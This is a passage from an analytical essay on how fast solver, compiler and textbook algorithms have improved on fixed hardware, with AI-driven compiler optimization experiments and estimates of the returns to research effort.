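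Compilers also let people write simpler code without making it slow, so Proebsting's choice between speed and productivity is partly a false one. Bill Pugh, whom Scott also cites, made this argument soon after the law appeared. The programming language V is an example. Its own compiler translates directly into machine code and does very little optimization, but V can also translate a program into C and pass it to Clang. In the BenchGen tests, a program took about 3,200 seconds with the first method and 270 seconds with the second. This factor of 12 is much larger than the 2.44 for C and C++ programs, though V's own compiler may also have other weaknesses.

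Better optimization can let programmers use convenient features that would once have been too slow. The resulting program may be no faster than before, but it takes less work to write. Tests that compare old and new compilers miss much of this benefit because they need source code that the old compiler can handle, and programmers often wrote such code to suit the compilers of its time.

New hardware is another reason to keep improving compilers. Lopes and Regehr, in *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, expect compilers to become more important as languages become higher-level and processor clock speeds stop rising. An old compiler cannot use instructions that did not exist when it was written. This is one reason Makarov's test, which let each version of GCC use the newest instructions it supported, found larger gains than the earlier measurements with standard settings.

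Gains can be much larger on numerical code. The most extreme case is Libquantum, a benchmark program that simulates a quantum computer. *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012) reports that its score rose 18-fold with no change in the hardware. Most of Libquantum's work takes place in one inner loop, so a compiler that handles that loop well speeds up the whole program. Some of the gain may also come from compiler settings that spread work over several cores. Libquantum's gain, like that of the LP model that became 43,000 times faster, is a poor guide to the average gain.

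Restricted languages make optimization easier because the compiler has less to prove. A C compiler must always allow for the possibility that two lists overlap in memory, as in the project loop. When a program passes two lists to a Fortran function that changes one of them, the compiler can generally assume they don't overlap. In *Can Large Language Models Recover Semantic Optimization Opportunities That Compilers Miss?*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such facts can speed up programs. When the strongest AI model in their test identified low-level facts like these and rewrote C or C++ programs to use them, the median speedup was 3.1 times. The researchers chose programs with a known opportunity for optimization, so an average program would gain much less.

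### Compiler optimizations found by AI

Some AI systems improve the compiler itself. In *Magellan*, Chen and colleagues at Google had Gemini models rewrite the part of LLVM that decides which function calls to inline. The system compiled a real application with each new set of rules, measured the result and made further changes to the best sets.

The first goal was to make programs smaller. After a day and a half, the evolved rules made a search application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's own rules did. On more than ten other Google programs, the average reduction was 8.79%, slightly better than the 8.52% from a neural network that Google already used. The new rules were 143 lines long, compared with 2,115 for the human-written version, which has to serve more purposes.

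Making programs faster was harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro started with rules that never inlined anything, and its rules stopped improving while the test program was still 2.4% slower than with LLVM's own rules. Gemini 3 Pro started from the same point and had not beaten LLVM's rules after about a week. It beat them only when it continued from Gemini 2.5 Pro's best attempt, and the final rules made the test program 0.61% faster. That equals roughly two to seven months of ordinary compiler progress. The test program was Clang, which the search had also used to select the rules, so the gain on other software could be smaller. In a separate experiment on register allocation, the evolved rules remained 0.15% behind the human-written ones.

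Other projects have also reported larger gains in code size than in speed. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) lists learned methods that reduced code size by 3.01% in 2023, 7.3% in 2024 and 8.46% in 2025, relative to LLVM's most aggressive size setting. The tests used different programs and compiler versions, so the increase may not be entirely due to better methods. *GRACE* (2025), which automatically selects sequences of optimizations, achieved an average reduction of 10.3% with LLVM 18. Size is an easier target for automated search because one measurement is exact, while running times vary between runs.

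AI agents have also tried to write individual optimizations. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, gave them 19 tasks that LLVM's developers had already completed. In one task, an expression shifts the binary number 100 right by x places and keeps only the last digit. The result is 1 only if x is 2, so the compiler can replace two instructions with one comparison. The human developer also covered a related pattern, in which the starting number is a run of ones. OpenAI's Codex agent handled only the pattern in the original report, and only for one of the two kinds of shift.

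None of the agents matched the human developers on both correctness and usefulness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was as reliable as the humans, but its optimizations improved far fewer programs. Gemini 3 Flash improved about as many programs as the humans did, but made more mistakes. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the results are a weak guide to what agents can do now.

A second group of systems rewrites the compiler's input or output without changing the compiler itself. *SuperCoder* (2025) describes a model that rewrites the assembly code GCC produces. On a benchmark of short programs, its versions ran 1.46 times as fast on average as GCC's at -O3, and 95.0% passed their tests. At recent rates, conventional compilers would take at least a decade to improve that much. But a compiler that broke one program in 20 would be unusable, and passing tests does not prove that a program is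 correct for every input. Practical use would require a reliable way to check each rewrite.

Jiang and colleagues tested five AI models on programs that came with related code, tests and documentation. A model could learn from these that a list is always sorted, for example, and rewrite the program to take advantage of that. A compiler normally can't use such information. In 83% of its attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the models, produced a correct change that made the program at least 5% faster than the best result from Clang at -O3, with or without profiles and optimization across files.

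The speedups were much smaller on real software. On 100 programs that Jiang and colleagues wrote for the test, the median speedup from correct changes ranged from 1.95× to 7.29×, depending on the model. On 20 cases from established scientific software, it ranged from 1.04× to 1.29×.

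## How typical these fields are of algorithms in general

On constant hardware, LP, MIP and SAT solvers and compilers improved at very different rates:

| Field and period | Algorithmic speedup per year | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| LP, 1988–2002 | 74% | cheaper and fewer iterations |
| LP, 2001–2020 | 12% | better choice of method for each model |
| MIP, 2001–2020 | 22% | smaller search trees |
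| SAT, 2003–2016 | about 26% | fewer dead ends |
| Compilers, 2003–2024 | 1–4% | cheaper steps |

In Koch and colleagues' experiments, better hardware increased speed by about 16% a year between 2001 and 2020. Algorithmic progress was faster than that in MIP and SAT solvers and far slower in compilers. Surveys of more than a hundred textbook problems suggest that such moderate, steady progress is unusual. For around half of the problems, algorithms have hardly improved since the first one appeared, while for about one in seven they improved far more than hardware did.

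### Removing search and making steps cheaper

MIP and SAT solvers gained more than compilers largely because they search. A cutting plane or a learned clause can save a solver from exploring whole branches of the search tree, whereas most compiler optimizations make each step of a fixed procedure faster. Much of the progress in LP also came from making steps faster, since an LP solver has no search tree to shrink.

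Reducing the amount of search also gives a larger speedup on harder instances, because a method that makes every search tree a third shallower shrinks a deep tree by a much larger factor than a shallow one. Reducing the computation in each step speeds up both searches by the same factor.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found such a pattern in the SAT contests of 2007, 2009 and 2011. Grace took 189 industrial and handcrafted instances that appeared in two consecutive contests and compared the fastest times:

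| Fastest time in the earlier contest | Instances | Reduction in time per year |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 s | 20 | 9% |
| 1 to 100 s | 59 | 14% |
| Over 100 s | 110 | 24% |

Luck may explain part of the difference, because an instance that happened to take unusually long in one contest will tend to look easier in the next. Among randomly generated formulas, the types that took longer to solve improved more when Grace compared relatively easy formulas of each type, but not when Grace compared relatively hard ones.

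### Grace's six domains

Grace wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wanted to know how quickly AI software might improve once AI systems could work on it. The report collects whatever data were easy to find:

| Domain | Measure | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | contest times | 5–15% less time per year |
| Games | ratings of chess and Go programs | 50 Elo points a year in chess, one stone in Go |
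| Factoring | largest number factored | from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 |
| Physics simulation | published estimates of effective speed | about half from hardware |
| Operations research | mainly tests of MIP solvers | speed doubled each year |
| Machine learning | accuracy in speech, language and vision | steeply diminishing gains in percentage points |

Grace concluded that algorithmic gains had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains. That comparison is based mainly on chess, Go and the physics simulations. The computing time behind the factoring records had grown about ten-thousandfold, so Grace could not tell how much of the progress was due to better algorithms. The machine learning data show accuracy but don't separate the effects of algorithms from those of computers and training data.

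The split between hardware and software is also uncertain for games. As *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* explains, Grace estimated how much a program gains from faster hardware and credited software with the rest. Estimates of the gain from doubling a processor's speed ranged from almost nothing to 60 Elo points. (A lead of 100 points means winning roughly 65% of games.) If processor speed doubles every two years, software accounts for 20 of the 50 points gained each year when a doubling adds 60 points, and for 35 when it adds 30.

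Later estimates for chess also disagree. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites a study by Adamczewski that found hardware about twice as important as software. A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021), who had run chess experiments, put software's share at around 70%. That estimate relied on eight years of progress in the Stockfish engine, and another commenter objected that matches between versions of one engine exaggerate the gains.

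The SAT figure should be higher and the MIP figure lower. Grace's summary gives 5–15% a year for SAT, but the data in the same report show that solving times for industrial and handcrafted instances fell by 19% a year. This is a speedup of roughly 24% a year, close to the 26% estimated from the Time Leap Challenge. The annual doubling for MIP comes from Bixby's chained comparisons of CPLEX releases, which extrapolate beyond what the old versions could solve. Lodi's more cautious test implies 30% a year.

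The range of 50 to 100% is therefore a rough impression. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats it "with low confidence" and adds no new measurements.

### A survey of 113 textbook problems

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, chose their problems more systematically. They took 113 problems from 57 textbooks and used more than 1,137 research papers to trace the algorithms for each. They call the algorithms for one problem a family. They count an algorithm as an improvement if it lowers the family's worst-case complexity, or how the number of steps in the worst case grows with the problem's size, n. On average, a family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

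One example is the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the consecutive stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. In the list 3, −5, 4, 2, −1, 6, −8, 1, the best stretch is 4, 2, −1, 6, with a sum of 11. The obvious method adds up every possible stretch, which takes on the order of n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Kadane's algorithm from 1982 goes through the list once, keeping track of the best sum ending at the current number. That sum is the larger of the current number alone and the current number plus the best sum ending at the previous number. For this list, these sums are 3, −2, 4, 6, 5, 11, 3 and 4, and the largest, 11, is the answer.

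Suppose a computer carries out a billion steps a second. Ignoring constant factors, the successive algorithms would take:

| Algorithm | Steps | n = 1,000 | n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force, 1977 | n³ | 1 s | 32 years |
| Grenander | n² | 0.001 s | 17 minutes |
| Shamos | n log n | 0.00001 s | 0.02 s |
| Kadane, 1982 | n | 0.000001 s | 0.001 s |

The last algorithm is a million times faster than the first for a list of a thousand numbers, and a trillion times faster for a million numbers. Averaged over the 44 years to 2021, that is 37% a year at the smaller size and 87% at the larger. But the whole speedup happened within five years, and the complexity can't be improved further because any method has to read the whole list.

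Sherry and Thompson did the same calculation for 110 families and compared the results with the SPECInt benchmark, a measure of processor performance:

| Problem size | Families that outpaced hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family would improve faster than hardware only at problem sizes above about a trillion. Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement even on large problems, but 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because a polynomial-time algorithm replaced an exponential one. In 1971, for example, two successive papers cut the time needed to arrange data in an optimal search tree from exponential to n³ and then to n log n.

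Some families have stopped improving because nothing is left to gain. The Computing Community Consortium (2024) gives the example of matrix chain multiplication, the problem of finding the order for multiplying a series of matrices that takes the least computation. A cubic-time method appeared in 1953 and a nearly linear one some 30 years later, and researchers then proved that no algorithm can have a better complexity. Liu's *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (2022) found that over three quarters of Sherry and Thompson's problems were already very close to optimal. Later papers by the same research group use the stricter standard of having reached the optimum, and give figures of 64% and around half.

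Surveys of other kinds of progress show a similar split. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, found that nearly 80% of 118 families had never improved in memory use. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, asked how much users gain by accepting a small error. Only about 20% of the problems had benefited, but some of the gains were very large. Finding the shortest tour of 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate method can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes, and its tour is guaranteed to be at most 1.5 times the optimal length.

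MIP and SAT solvers don't fit anywhere in Sherry and Thompson's distribution. Sherry and Thompson count a change from one exponential-time algorithm to another as no improvement, because large worst cases remain out of reach. The solvers' worst-case time is still exponential, so by that rule all their gains since the 1990s would count as zero, even though they have become faster on the instances people want to solve.

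Because this measure leaves out constant factors, it can also include improvements that nobody can use. Some fast methods for matrix multiplication have such large constant factors that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented them. Such cases seem to be rare. For 65% of the algorithm families, Sherry and Thompson could reconstruct the number of steps with the constants included, and the improvements were almost the same size as without them.

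### How fields become examples

Sherry and Thompson object that the US president's advisers based their 2010 claim about algorithms in many areas on data from linear programming solvers alone. Linear programming became the example because it had improved so much, so its record is weak evidence of how much the average field has improved.

Grace's SAT data show how large this effect can be. João Marques-Silva collected solving times to illustrate the field's rapid progress. One of his instances took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a 180,000-fold speedup, though it is unclear whether the computers were the same. Solving the contest instances, which the organizers chose without knowing how much solving times would improve, became only about 1.5 times faster every two years. Even Marques-Silva's collection had one instance that no solver finished within the time limit in any year.

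Grace therefore trusts contests more than retrospective collections, and is wary of the physics figures, which come from a 2004 report that argued for spending on large simulations. According to that report, better algorithms made simulations of spin systems (simple models of magnetism) ten million times faster between 1970 and 1995, while computers became a thousand times faster.

Contests need a task with a clear score, and developers work toward that score, so measurable qualities may improve faster than others that users care about. One reader of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, the post that announced Grace's report of the same title, suspected that the six domains were simply those with the most accessible data.

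Another reader gave an example that suggests the compiler record is unrepresentative. On the same hardware, a 2012 version of Chrome ran a JavaScript benchmark 134 times faster than the first version of Firefox, from 2002, or about 64% faster each year. Four large companies were competing to run JavaScript quickly. Like early CPLEX, JavaScript started far behind the state of the art, and much of the gain probably came from applying techniques that compiler developers already knew.

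Selection can also favor fields where progress is slow. In the discussion of Christiano's post, one participant argued that chess has an unusually long record because its progress was slow and steady. A problem that one breakthrough solves soon stops being a useful benchmark, and a problem on which nobody makes progress attracts few contests. LP, MIP and SAT were probably selected the same way. They are a reasonable guide to fields in which many people keep improving practical software, but a poor one to how much a randomly chosen algorithm has improved.

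### Why algorithms might keep pace with hardware

In several well-measured fields, algorithms and hardware contributed gains of roughly similar size. Neither gain was more than about three times the other in Bixby's average results for LP or in those of Koch and colleagues for LP and MIP. The SAT experiment ended in a tie, and Erdil and Besiroglu found a roughly even split in image recognition.

Hanson (2013), in *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, finds it strange that hardware and algorithms improve at similar rates, since huge companies develop hardware in a coordinated way, while many small groups develop algorithms, each for its own special problem. He considers whether both grow fast because they are digital, but many other digital technologies don't. He also doubts that better programming tools drive both, or that better algorithms make each new generation of chips possible.

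The match is looser than it sounds, because compilers are a clear exception, as are the half of textbook problems that barely improved. People are also more likely to publish a comparison when algorithms do well in it. Still, a rough match in LP, MIP, SAT and perhaps chess needs some explanation, and there are three main possibilities.

Researchers may find better algorithms without faster computers, in which case the similar rates are a coincidence. Kadane's algorithm for the maximum subarray problem fits this account, since devising it didn't require a faster machine. Some of the theory behind the 1998 MIP release also fits, since it had been available for decades.

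**Ideas that help only at larger scale.** Hanson later added that people may already know better algorithms that don't work well on small machines. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar point about methods with a large fixed overhead. Suppose one method takes n² steps and another takes 10,000n. Both take 100 million steps when n is 10,000, and the second is faster only above that size. If a computer has time for only a million steps, the first method can handle problems of size 1,000 and the second only 100. Users will switch to the second once computers are fast enough, and the switch will look like algorithmic progress.

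Even without a fixed overhead, the measured gain from algorithms can grow just because hardware improves. Suppose a method that takes n steps replaces one that takes n² steps, and users always choose the largest problem the new method can handle. If a computer can manage a million steps, n is a million and so is the speedup. If computers become 1,000 times faster, both rise to a billion. The apparent gain from algorithms has then grown as much as the hardware, even though the new method has not changed.

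Algorithms may improve as developers get more computing power for experiments, because developers may have plenty of ideas but be unable to test which ones work. Hanson thinks this roughly fits what he has heard about algorithm design, and it is plausible for solvers, whose developers test changes on hundreds or thousands of instances. If this is right, cutting research budgets would delay algorithmic gains only a little, and software that improves itself would be less able to improve faster than hardware.

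### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Christiano proposed a test for chess and offered up to $10,000 to anyone who carried it out well. The test measures how little computing power a new engine needs to beat an old engine running on old hardware, and how much the old engine needs to beat the new one running on new hardware. If the new engine needs only 1% of the old hardware's computing power, and the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware's, then the new engine is 100 times more efficient at the old level of play and 10,000 times more efficient at the new level. The 100-fold difference between these results reflects adaptation to bigger computers. If scale played no part, the two results should be about equal.

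For SAT, the four-way test by Fichte and colleagues comes close to this design. Even on the 1999 computer, the modern solvers together solved more than twice as many instances as the old ones, so a good part of the gain did not depend on new hardware. But adaptation to hardware mattered too, since the 2019 contest winner did worse on that machine than a 2016 solver.

Sherry and Thompson checked how constant factors changed within algorithm families, and their results count against high overhead as a general explanation. If most better algorithms were faster only on large problems because of their overhead, the constants should have grown from the first algorithm in a family to the last, but on average they hardly grew. The check could not cover every family, however, and the most complicated algorithms may be the hardest to reconstruct.

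Single processors had recently begun improving more slowly, while machines with many processors were still improving. If Hanson's explanation based on experiments is right, progress should therefore slow on algorithms that run one step at a time, but not on parallel ones. Tontici (2024), in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, found that more problems had seen parallel improvements than sequential ones since the 1980s, which seems to fit. But according to Li and colleagues, progress on exact sequential algorithms peaked in the 1970s, long before improvements in single processors slowed. Progress on parallel algorithms peaked in the 1980s, although parallel hardware kept improving.

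The prediction therefore fails for textbook algorithms, which researchers mostly develop and analyze on paper. It could still hold for solvers, where progress depends on testing. To find out, one would have to compare teams of similar size with different amounts of computing power, or follow a team whose test machines stopped improving. Grace's report has little data of this kind, because the work that goes into an algorithm is much harder to measure than the resulting speed.

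## Whether gains slowed as research effort grew

Progress in LP solving slowed sharply around the end of the 1990s. MIP solving probably slowed a few years later and has since improved by a fairly steady 16% or so a year. If research effort kept growing over that time, even this steady rate means each researcher achieved less than before. How much less is uncertain, because researchers have measured speedups far more carefully than the effort behind them.

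### Comparing the yearly rates

All of these speedups are for constant hardware:

| Field | Period | Speedup | Rate per year | Software compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 1988–2002 | 2,360 | 74% | CPLEX |
| LP | 1997–2001 | 2.3 | 23% | CPLEX |
| LP | 2001–2020 | 9 | 12% | best solvers of each period |
| MIP | 1991–2007 | 67.9 | 30% | CPLEX |
| MIP | 1997–2002 | about 12 | 64% | CPLEX |
| MIP | 2002–2012 | 4.71 | 17% | CPLEX |
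| MIP | 2001–2020 | 50 | 22% | best solvers of each period |
| SAT | 2003–2016 | about 20 | 26% | contest solvers |
| Compilers | 2003–2024 | – | 1–4% | GCC and LLVM |

The first two LP rows are fairly comparable, because both come from Bixby's tests of CPLEX on almost 700 real models. If the years from 1997 to 2001 contributed a factor of 2.3, the other ten years must have contributed a factor of about 1,000, which is a doubling every year. Progress on typical models therefore slowed from about 100% a year to 23%. (Bixby's rounded figure of three orders of magnitude between 1987 and 2001 gives 64% a year for the whole period instead of 74%, which doesn't change the picture.)

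Progress had slowed mainly on models that were already fairly easy. On linear programs with more than 500,000 rows, the speedup between 1997 and 2001 still exceeded 110% a year.

The slowdown in LP is probably real. The LP figure for 2001 to 2020 comes from different instances and several products, but Koch and colleagues left out easy LPs and let the new solvers use eight cores. Both choices should raise the measured speedup, yet the rate was only 12% a year.

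A single recent release is weak evidence about the trend. Gurobi 12.0, released in late 2024, improved the three main LP methods by only 2.2% to 4.4%, and the company's head of research said that LP gains "are not easy to achieve". Two years later, Gurobi reported that version 14.0 was 24% faster than 13.0 with dual simplex and 22% faster with the barrier method.

For MIP, the drop from 64% to 17% a year is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it looks, because the earlier period includes the 1998 release. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), which reproduces Bixby's chart of CPLEX and Gurobi releases from 1990 to 2019, puts that release's speedup at almost tenfold. Dividing the earlier period's factor of 12 by 10 leaves a factor of only 1.2 for the rest of the five years, or 4% a year. The two factors come from different tests, so the 4% is very rough, but it shows how much one release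 can affect the rate over a short period.

Progress has looked steadier since 2002. Excluding the gain from using several cores, Koch and colleagues' speedup for 2001 to 2020 is about 17-fold. Dividing that by the 4.71 for 2002 to 2012 leaves 3.5 for the following eight years, or 17% a year, the same rate as in the previous decade. Gurobi's own figures imply roughly 14% to 18% a year since 2012, and 16% a year for its last three releases. These estimates use different instances and rely partly on vendors' claims, but none points to a slowdown in MIP after 2002.

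Speed gains in the academic solver SCIP did shrink. *Enabling Research through the SCIP Optimization Suite 8.0* (2023) reports that version 8.0 was 17% faster than 7.0 in a test on 1,708 instances, and 12% faster on those that both versions solved. Version 10.0 was only 2% faster than 9.0 on instances that earlier versions had solved. The fair comparison is therefore between 12% and 2%, though the team also had goals other than speed.

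Bixby's chained comparisons, by contrast, show MIP speed doubling every 13 months for 21 years, or about 90% a year, with surprisingly little variation, according to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. The paper adds that averaging over many problems smooths the trend, and that Bixby, as head of Gurobi, had an incentive to show a lot of progress. Even this series seems to slow down later. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a speedup of 780,000 times between 1991 and 2015. Bixby's factor for 1991 to 2007 was 29,530, so the next eight years contributed a factor of 26, or 51% a year.

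There are too few comparable measurements of SAT solvers and compilers to say firmly whether their gains slowed. The number of contest instances the best SAT solvers could finish rose faster before 2008 than after, but that number doesn't convert into a speedup. GCC's highest rate of improvement, 3.6% a year, comes from the most recent test. That test used a single synthetic program, so it is weak evidence that compiler progress has accelerated.

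### How a steady rate can hide falling productivity

Suppose 100 researchers make a solver 20% faster every year, and twenty years later 670 researchers produce the same yearly gain. Progress has not slowed, but each researcher contributes less than a sixth as much to it as before.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research productivity, the yearly growth rate divided by the number of researchers, across the US economy. The density of computer chips grew by about 35% a year for nearly half a century, but the number of researchers needed for each doubling rose more than 18-fold, so research productivity in chips fell by 6.8% a year. For the economy as a whole, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had slowed a little, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. They found similar declines for most crops,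 for new drugs and in more than 85% of the firms they examined.

Economists often describe this with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, A, which for a solver is its speed on fixed hardware. I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β determines how much harder further progress becomes as the software improves. The exponent λ determines how much adding effort at one time speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises the rate by only 41%, perhaps because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

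If β and λ both equal 1 and effort stays constant, a solver that starts out improving at 20% a year gains the same absolute amount of speed each year, going from 1 to 1.2 to 1.4 and so on. After 20 years it is five times as fast but improving at only 4% a year. To keep the solver improving at 20% a year, the field would have to increase its effort by 20% a year.

For growth to stay steady, the right side of the equation has to stay constant, so I^λ must grow as fast as A^β. Writing g_A and g_I for the growth rates of efficiency and effort, this means λg_I = βg_A, or

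r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

The ratio r is called the returns to research effort. If r is 2, each doubling of effort eventually comes with two doublings of speed. When r is low, effort must grow faster to sustain the same rate of progress. The value r = 1 is a threshold mainly in models where the software itself does the research.

Research productivity can fall quickly even where r is high. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the US economy. If λ is 1, r is 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy. Research productivity fell faster in chips because effort there grew so fast, even though each doubling of effort produced far more progress than in the wider economy.

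Some economists dispute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that steady exponential growth is an odd baseline. Chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so unsurprisingly the next doubling took many more people than the first. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it doesn't change r, which describes only how much effort a given percentage gain requires.

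*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tracked the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that the number of patents per unit of research input had risen, while the firms' average growth after accounting for patents had declined. Patents are a loose measure of ideas, but solver developers similarly report that they still have plenty of new techniques, and that each one helps fewer instances than the last.

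### Estimates for LP and SAT solvers

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for several kinds of software. As a measure of effort, they counted the authors of papers that OpenAlex, a catalog of research publications, lists under each subject. They give these results for solvers:

| Field | Assumed doubling time of speed | Simple ratio g_A/g_I | Median r | 90% interval |
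|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| SAT | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

A ninefold speedup for LP over 20 years is a growth rate of ln(9)/20, or 11.0% a year. (These rates are compounded continuously, so they are slightly lower than the yearly rates above.) Since the simple ratio for LP is 1.51, the number of authors must have grown by about 11.0%/1.51, or 7.3% a year, which is a little more than fourfold in 20 years. The same calculation for SAT gives author growth of 8.3% a year.

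The LP estimate thus depends on two growth rates, and either could be wrong. Many authors who write about linear programming presumably use solvers for other research and never improve one. With the same 11.0% growth in speed, different assumptions about effort give:

| Growth in effort per year | Simple ratio |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3.7 |
| 7.3% | 1.5 |
| 15% | 0.7 |

The choice of period matters even more. If the number of authors had also grown by 7.3% a year in the 1990s, Bixby's speedup for 1988 to 2002 would give a ratio of 7.6. The ratio equals r only if growth is steady, and LP speed clearly did not grow steadily.

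Erdil and colleagues used a Bayesian method to get from the simple ratio to a median and an interval. They started with very broad assumptions about β and λ, under which r had a median of 1 and a 90% interval of 0.03 to 37.5. They then updated these assumptions on one figure per field for the growth in speed. For LP, this narrowed the interval greatly but hardly moved the median, from 1 to 1.08. Because the median started at 1, the result is weak evidence that r for LP is near 1.

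Another problem with the SAT estimate is that nobody measured the two-year doubling time. Erdil and colleagues inferred it by combining the usual version of Moore's law, in which hardware efficiency doubles every two years, with the abstract of the Time Leap Challenge, where Fichte and colleagues write that algorithms had "at least as much impact" as hardware.

Over the 21 years that Erdil and colleagues assign to SAT, a doubling every two years would give a speedup of about 1,400 times. The new computer in the Time Leap Challenge was probably only about 20 times faster than the old one. If software made SAT solvers 20 times faster between 2003 and 2016, the growth rate was 23% a year instead of 35%, and the simple ratio falls from 4.2 to 2.8. The published 90% interval doesn't account for this kind of error, because the method takes the doubling time as given.

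The author counts allow at least a rough estimate of research productivity. If effort on MIP grew 7.3% a year, as the number of LP authors did, it rose 3.7-fold between 2002 and 2020. At a steady rate of progress, each unit of effort would have achieved 73% less in 2020 than in 2002. For LP, growth in speed fell to about a fifth of its earlier rate, so productivity would have fallen much more, roughly 16-fold between the middle of Bixby's period and the middle of Koch and colleagues'.

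### What better data show for a chess engine

Stockfish, a free chess engine, has much better development records than any solver. Its developers regularly measure how much stronger each new version is, and they test proposed changes on a shared network of computers called Fishtest, which logs the number of tests. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of strength and daily counts of completed tests.

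Doubling a computer's speed is worth about 99 Elo points of playing strength to the chess engine Stockfish, so a version that gains 99 points counts as twice as efficient. On this measure, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year while the number of tests grew by 23% a year. The simple ratio of the two growth rates is therefore 0.55/0.23, or about 2.4.

Fitting the Jones equation to the full series gives a much lower r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, based on best estimates of 0.48 for β and 0.39 for λ. At that r, progress would eventually settle at about 19% a year if tests kept growing by 23% a year. In the fitted model, much of the observed 55% is temporary, because the early gains were easier. The simple ratio assumes that progress had already settled.

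If researchers had only a first and a last measurement for Stockfish, as Koch and colleagues did for LP solvers, they would overestimate its r by a factor of almost three. Correcting an error of that size would reduce the simple ratio for LP from 1.5 to about 0.5. There is no reason to expect the LP error to be the same size, or even in the same direction, but the chess result shows how large such an error can be.

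Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary by the same researchers, puts more weight on the chess estimate than on the others. But that estimate also has weaknesses. Tests, its measure of research effort, reflect the computing used in development as well as people's work. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, so progress may cause effort as well as result from it. The introduction of a small neural network in 2020 also produced a large jump that the model has to treat as luck.

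A long series doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues had 67 years of data, but efficiency and the number of researchers had risen together so closely that they could not estimate β and λ separately. By their rule of thumb, the 67 years held only about as much information as three independent years. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. Solver records could have the same problem if speed and team sizes both grew smoothly. Years in which a team suddenly grew or shrank would be more useful.

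### Looking for better measures of effort

HiGHS comes close to such a case. Its MIP performance stalled from when its only MIP expert left until another developer arrived. This is good evidence that effort matters, but a change from one developer to none and back can't show how much a tenth or a hundredth developer would add.

Commercial companies employ larger teams but rarely publish their sizes. When Gurobi announced Achterberg's promotion to head of research, it called the department "growing" but gave no number. The number of companies has grown. Huang and colleagues list five new solvers from Chinese firms between 2019 and 2024: COPT, MindOpt, OptVerse, LeOPT and TAYLOR. But a new company first has to rebuild what its rivals already have, so total employment in the industry probably grows faster than the effort put into new ideas.

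It is hard to judge research effort from the number of contest entries, because a team can submit several variants of a solver in a week, while one person may spend years on a program such as Kissat. Of the 22 single-core solvers on one chart of the 2025 SAT Competition results, 12 have "Kissat" in their names, so many entries are small changes to one program. Codel and colleagues report that 26 single-core and 8 parallel solvers took part that year, whereas the organizers received 64 submissions in 2020. This difference doesn't show that effort halved, partly because the two counts may not cover the same tracks.

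Any measure of research effort should also include the computing power used for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) combines the growth rates of researchers and computing, weighting each by its share of spending. Suppose a solver company spends 80% of its budget on salaries and 20% on test machines. If its staff grows by 5% a year and its computing by 30%, effort grows by 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%, or 10% a year. Counting only staff would halve the measured growth in effort and double r.

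*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this bias for AI software, where computing grew very quickly. Some gains that researchers credit to better ideas may have been possible only because computers improved. The same could be true of solvers, whose developers also rely on fast machines for testing. If so, the estimates of r for LP and SAT based on author counts are too high.

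The most useful record would list the people who worked on each solver release, the computing they used for tests, and the release's speedup on a fixed set of instances. Vendors probably have most of this information. For open-source projects such as HiGHS, SCIP and GCC, researchers could reconstruct part of it from the public history of code changes.

### A rough figure for compilers

For compilers, an illustration has to do, because good figures for the growth of research effort are lacking. Suppose effort grew by 7% to 8% a year, as the number of LP and SAT authors did. Since compilers improved by 1% to 4% a year, the simple ratio would be between about 0.1 and 0.6. The table sets this beside the other estimates and adds a similar illustration for MIP:

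| Field | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effort | Simple ratio | Fitted r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, two-year doubling | 35% | 8% (authors) | 4.2 | 3.54 |
| SAT, Time Leap estimate | 23% | 8% (authors) | 2.8 | – |
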